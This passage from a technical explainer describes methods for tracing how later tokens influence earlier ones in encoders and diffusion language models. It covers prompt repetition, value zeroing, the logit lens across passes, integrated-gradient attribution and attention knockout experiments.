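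| Design | Prompt words read later prompt words | Output words read later output words | Prompt words read the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | no | no | no |
| Encoder | yes | no separate output | no separate output |
| Prefix mask | yes | no | no |
| Causal prompt, two-way output | no | yes, within a block | no |
| Full two-way diffusion | yes | yes | yes |

The smallest change to the causal mask opens a single row in one layer. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token, a marker that begins every sequence, read the whole prompt at one chosen layer. All other rows stay causal. Later tokens already attend heavily to this marker, so it can pass on a summary of the prompt. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with step-by-step prompting alone.

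This small change also lets "fish" influence "bank" indirectly. The marker attends to "fish" at the chosen layer, and "bank" attends to the marker at the next layer. The attention weight from "bank" to "fish" is still zero in every head and layer, so anyone who checked only the attention row for "bank" would wrongly conclude that "fish" has no influence there.

### Repeating the prompt

Users can get some of the benefit of two-way attention from an ordinary left-to-right model by giving it the prompt twice. In "They met at the bank to fish They met at the bank to fish", the second "bank" is at position 12 and can read the first "fish" at position 7. The cells for the first "bank", at position 5, depend only on the first five tokens, so the second copy doesn't change them.

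*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes the attention pattern as a grid of blocks, one for each pair of copies of the sentence. With two copies, each copy's attention to itself is causal. The mask puts no zeros in the block where the second copy attends to the first, so every word in the second copy can attend to every word of the sentence. The block where the first copy would attend to the second is all zeros.

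Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from four companies. When the models did not write out their reasoning, repetition improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never reduced it significantly. The largest gains came on tasks where the question follows a long list. On one task, which gives 50 names and then asks for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. With a single copy, the model has to compute the cells above the names before it reads the question, whereas the cells above the second copy of the names can use the question from the first copy.

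Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from length alone. When the models reasoned in writing, repetition made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties), perhaps because the reasoning often restates the prompt anyway. Repeating only part of the prompt may be enough. *PARTREP* (2026) appends only the tokens hardest to predict from their context, and keeps most of the gain with 59.4% of the key-value memory that full repetition uses.

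To study how "fish" affects "bank" in a repeated prompt, we should replace the first "fish" and compare the cells at position 12 in the original and changed prompts. A single lens reading there could be misleading, because the model can copy the continuation from the first sentence and will probably predict "to" with high confidence. Comparing position 5 with position 12 would not isolate the effect of "fish", because the two positions differ in more than their access to it.

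### Checking an encoder's attention

In an encoder's attention pattern, the entries above the diagonal show how much each position reads from later ones. In the earlier example without a mask, about half of the attention weight from "bank" went to "fish". As in other models, though, a large weight doesn't prove influence.

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced an intervention called value zeroing to measure what one position takes from another. To test how much "bank" depends on "fish" in a given layer, they set the value vector of "fish" to zero in every head and recompute the layer's output at "bank". The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs:

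$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(x_i^{\neg j},\, x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normal output at position $i$, and $x_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value from $j$. If the output at "bank" is normally (3, 4) and becomes (5, 0) without "fish", the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and the score is 0.4. If the output instead becomes (6, 8), the score is zero, because cosine distance ignores length. Unlike an attention weight, the score includes the effects of the feed-forward block, the residual connections and normalisation.

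One test of value zeroing used sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "Sara noticed ___ white hospitals", the missing word must be "these" rather than "this" because "hospitals" is plural, so the blank has to get information from a later position. In other sentences the deciding word comes first. BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding words. Yet its raw attention weights highlighted them less than random scores did. Value-weighted attention did much better, and value zeroing did better still.

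Mohebbi and colleagues also replaced each word with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct form dropped. They combined each method's scores across layers with rollout and compared the results with these drops. The rank correlation was −0.10 for raw attention, 0.19 for value-weighted attention and 0.26 for value zeroing. The correlation for value zeroing rose to 0.31 after the model was trained further on the task, so even the best scores poorly predict the effect of replacing a word.

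### Vocabulary readouts in models that fill in blanks

BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so its top layer predicts the token at each position instead of the next one. This is easy when the word is visible, and a logit lens will tend to show "bank" at the position of "bank" whether the sentence is about fishing or borrowing. The difference between the runs on those two sentences is more useful than either lens reading alone.

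Another option is to hide "bank" and read the lens's predictions at the blank in "They met at the ___ to fish". The lens might show "lake", or "library" if the sentence ends in "borrow" instead of "fish". This shows how the last word affects a prediction at an earlier position, but the hidden state at the blank may differ a good deal from the one at a visible "bank".

Many diffusion models also learn by filling in blanks. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The output starts as a row of blanks, and on each pass the model predicts a word for every blank. The software keeps one or a few of these predictions and discards the rest. The words it keeps stay fixed. A later word can therefore change the prediction at an earlier blank and the internal state at an earlier word, but it can't replace a word that is already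 there.

The blanks also affect one another before they contain any words. He and colleagues trained a second version of their model in which no blank could attend to another. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with their houses, pets and so on. The change blocked attention to both earlier and later blanks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from blocking the later ones.

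DiffusionGemma starts with random words instead of blanks and can replace any word in the block on any pass. A later word can therefore lead the model to rewrite an earlier one.

### An answer that changes after the reasoning

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. They recorded the most probable words at each position after every step. At step 3, the model's predictions were split between one-digit and two-digit answers, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4, its top answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning after the answer, including the square roots of the endpoints, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

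A left-to-right model can't do this, because its answer is already fixed when it writes the reasoning. Eight is correct if 400 doesn't count, since the squares then run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Including 400 would make nine correct, so the model may have changed its interpretation of "between" rather than its arithmetic.

The correction doesn't always happen. In some runs the model settled on a wrong answer early and kept it. This was common when a different answer would have shifted all the following words by one position.

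DiffusionGemma also estimates the length of its answer before it has chosen the words. The unused positions at the end of a block contain padding, and the model gives a probability of padding at every position. If $p_i$ is that probability at position $i$, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

For four positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.9 tokens. When Engels and colleagues asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences, the model's first pass gave padding a probability close to 1 at every position beyond 55. The final answer had 50 tokens. When they varied the number of sentences requested, the expected length after the first pass stayed close to the final length each time.

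In a third case, a token affected its neighbours before being replaced. The model had to continue a number series in which each term depends on earlier ones, while writing "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the later terms, and then changed the 3 to "Gold", so a reader of the finished text would not know the digit had been there.

All these readouts show the order in which the words changed, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. The answer changed from 9 to 8 after the reasoning appeared, but by then the model had also made three more passes over the question and the answer's position. Those passes might have corrected the answer whatever the reasoning contained. Even if the reasoning caused the correction, the readouts don't show which of its words mattered. Engels and colleagues list activation patching between passes as an open problem.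 They also had trouble getting the logit lens to work well on the model's intermediate layers, so these findings come from its output after each pass.

### The logit lens over layers and passes

In a diffusion model, each position has a cell for every layer on every pass. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the logit lens to all of these cells in four models and called the method the Diffusion Logit Lens. For each layer and pass, they calculated how often the lens's top word matched the final word at that position, which gave a surface over layers and passes.

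In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, agreement rose gradually in both directions:

| Layer | First pass | Middle pass | Last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

SEDD, another small model, showed a similar gradual rise. In the larger DREAM (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion), agreement stayed low through most layers, then jumped near layer 22 in DREAM and layer 26 in LLaDA.

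These percentages include words that are already visible, which the model only has to reproduce. In MDLM, agreement at visible positions exceeded 80% from about the middle layers on. At positions that were still blank, it rose from 3.6% on the first pass to 53.1% on the last. Agreement at blank positions is the better measure of how far the model has worked out a missing word.

The logit lens needs adjusting for each model. MDLM's final normalisation depends on how much of the text is still blank, and without this information the lens's predictions matched the final words at most about 8% of the time. DREAM's developers adapted it from a left-to-right model, and its output at one position still predicts the next token. In the phrase "the bank", for example, DREAM's prediction for "bank" is read at the position of "the".

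The surface can show that the prediction at an early blank became correct between two passes, but it can't reliably show which word caused the change. Several words usually appear between those passes, on both sides of the blank, and agreement rises in much the same way whichever of them was responsible.

### Attribution over passes

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, try to trace the model's output back to particular tokens. They choose a layer and a pass and record that layer's states twice, once with the prompt visible ($a$) and once with the prompt hidden ($a'$). The words generated so far are the same in both runs. They then move from $a'$ to $a$ in small steps and measure at each step how sensitive the model's output is to the states:

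$$\text{DLIG} = (a - a') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\big(a' + s\,(a - a')\big)\, ds$$

$F$ measures how strongly the model favours the words it has generated, and $\odot$ multiplies the two sides entry by entry. A position's score is the sum of its entries, and the scores of all positions add up to the difference the prompt makes to $F$.

Taking small steps avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. In the earlier example of a confident model, the score for "yes" was $20u$, and the gradient at $u = 1$ was almost zero. Over the whole path from $u = 0$ to $u = 1$, the log-probability of "yes" rises from $\ln 0.5$ to almost zero, so the method gives a score of about 0.69.

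The most relevant test used 1,000 five-sentence stories with the third sentence missing. DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model, filled the gap using the sentences on both sides. Attribution was highest just outside each edge of the gap and fell with distance. The earlier sentences received more, but the later ones contributed throughout, which could not happen in a left-to-right model. In the first passes, the model's reliance on the context had no connection with how well it reproduced the missing sentence, but a connection emerged in later passes. However, the model did the task badly, scoring about 12 out of 100 on word overlap.

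On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a version of the model trained for the task output "yes" too often. Its "yes" and "no" answers drew on the prompt at about the same depth, but its confidence in "yes" was high from the first pass, while it favoured "no" only slightly. On multi-step logic problems, attribution concentrated on the relevant facts even when the answer was wrong.

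Aswal and Hudelot present the scores as hypotheses to test with interventions. The scores describe the effect on everything the model has generated, so they don't isolate the effect of one later word on one earlier position. Each score belongs to a position in a chosen layer, so it may include information that came from other words.

### Attention in diffusion models

Attention patterns are useful for checking that a model can read later tokens. Software may apply a causal mask without the user noticing, and Aswal and Hudelot point out that their attribution scores would still add up correctly if it did. They therefore looked at an early position's attention in DiffuGPT-M's first layer and found that 92% of it went to later positions.

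*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) examined how DREAM's output attends to the prompt. The average attention weight fell quickly with distance, and more steeply in later passes. A few prompt positions were exceptions, and one received 25% of the attention on every pass and in most layers. The paper associates such positions with important tokens, such as those at segment boundaries, but they could also be attention sinks. The analysis covers attention from output words to an earlier prompt, so it provides little evidence about how later words alter earlier ones. Measuring that requires combining attention with replacement.

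### Testing how "fish" alters "bank"

Suppose that an encoder reads "They met at the bank to fish". To find out how "fish" alters "bank", we can proceed as follows:

1. Replace "fish" with "borrow", subtract the two states at "bank" in every layer, and record the length of the difference.
2. Decode the difference with a lens, as in the earlier two-prompt comparisons. Words about rivers on one side and money on the other would suggest that the last word affects which sense of "bank" the model represents.
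3. Find the heads in which "bank" gives the last word a large value-weighted attention. Check both runs, because a head may attend to "borrow" and ignore "fish".
4. Block those links with attention knockout in both runs, then subtract and decode again.
5. As a control, block the same number of links from "bank" to the last word in other heads.

We need to block the links in both runs because knockout itself changes the state at "bank". If we blocked them in only one run, the difference would mix the effect of the knockout with the effect of the word.

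With invented numbers, the results at one layer might look like this:

| Links from "bank" to the last word | Length of the difference at "bank" |
|---|---|
| None blocked | 10 |
| Blocked in the three heads from step 3 | 4 |
| Blocked in three other heads | 9 |
| Blocked in every head and layer | 3 |

The three heads matter much more than the control heads. A difference of 3 remains even with every direct link blocked, because "to" and the other words can attend to "fish", and "bank" can attend to those words. We could test this by also blocking their attention to "fish", which should reduce the difference to zero. If the words about rivers disappear from the lens at step 4, the three heads probably carried the information about the sense of "bank", though the lens may not show all the information that remains.

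In DiffusionGemma, the test only makes sense if both words are in the block that the model is revising, because attention within the prompt is causal. We would save the block after some pass, replace "fish" in a copy, and run one more pass on both the original and the copy. DiffusionGemma also gives each position a blend of the embeddings of its most likely words from the previous pass. This blend still contains "fish" after we change the word, so we have to replace the blend too.

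To follow the effect over several passes, we would use the same random numbers in both runs and put "borrow" back whenever the model overwrites it. Other words in the block may change in response and then affect "bank", so this measures the total effect of the replacement rather than the immediate effect measured in a single pass.

The same approach could test the square-numbers answer. We could save the block at step 4, when the answer was 9, insert reasoning that lists only seven squares, and hold that reasoning fixed. If the answer became 7, the later reasoning would have caused the change. If it still became 8, the model could correct the answer without relying on that reasoning.
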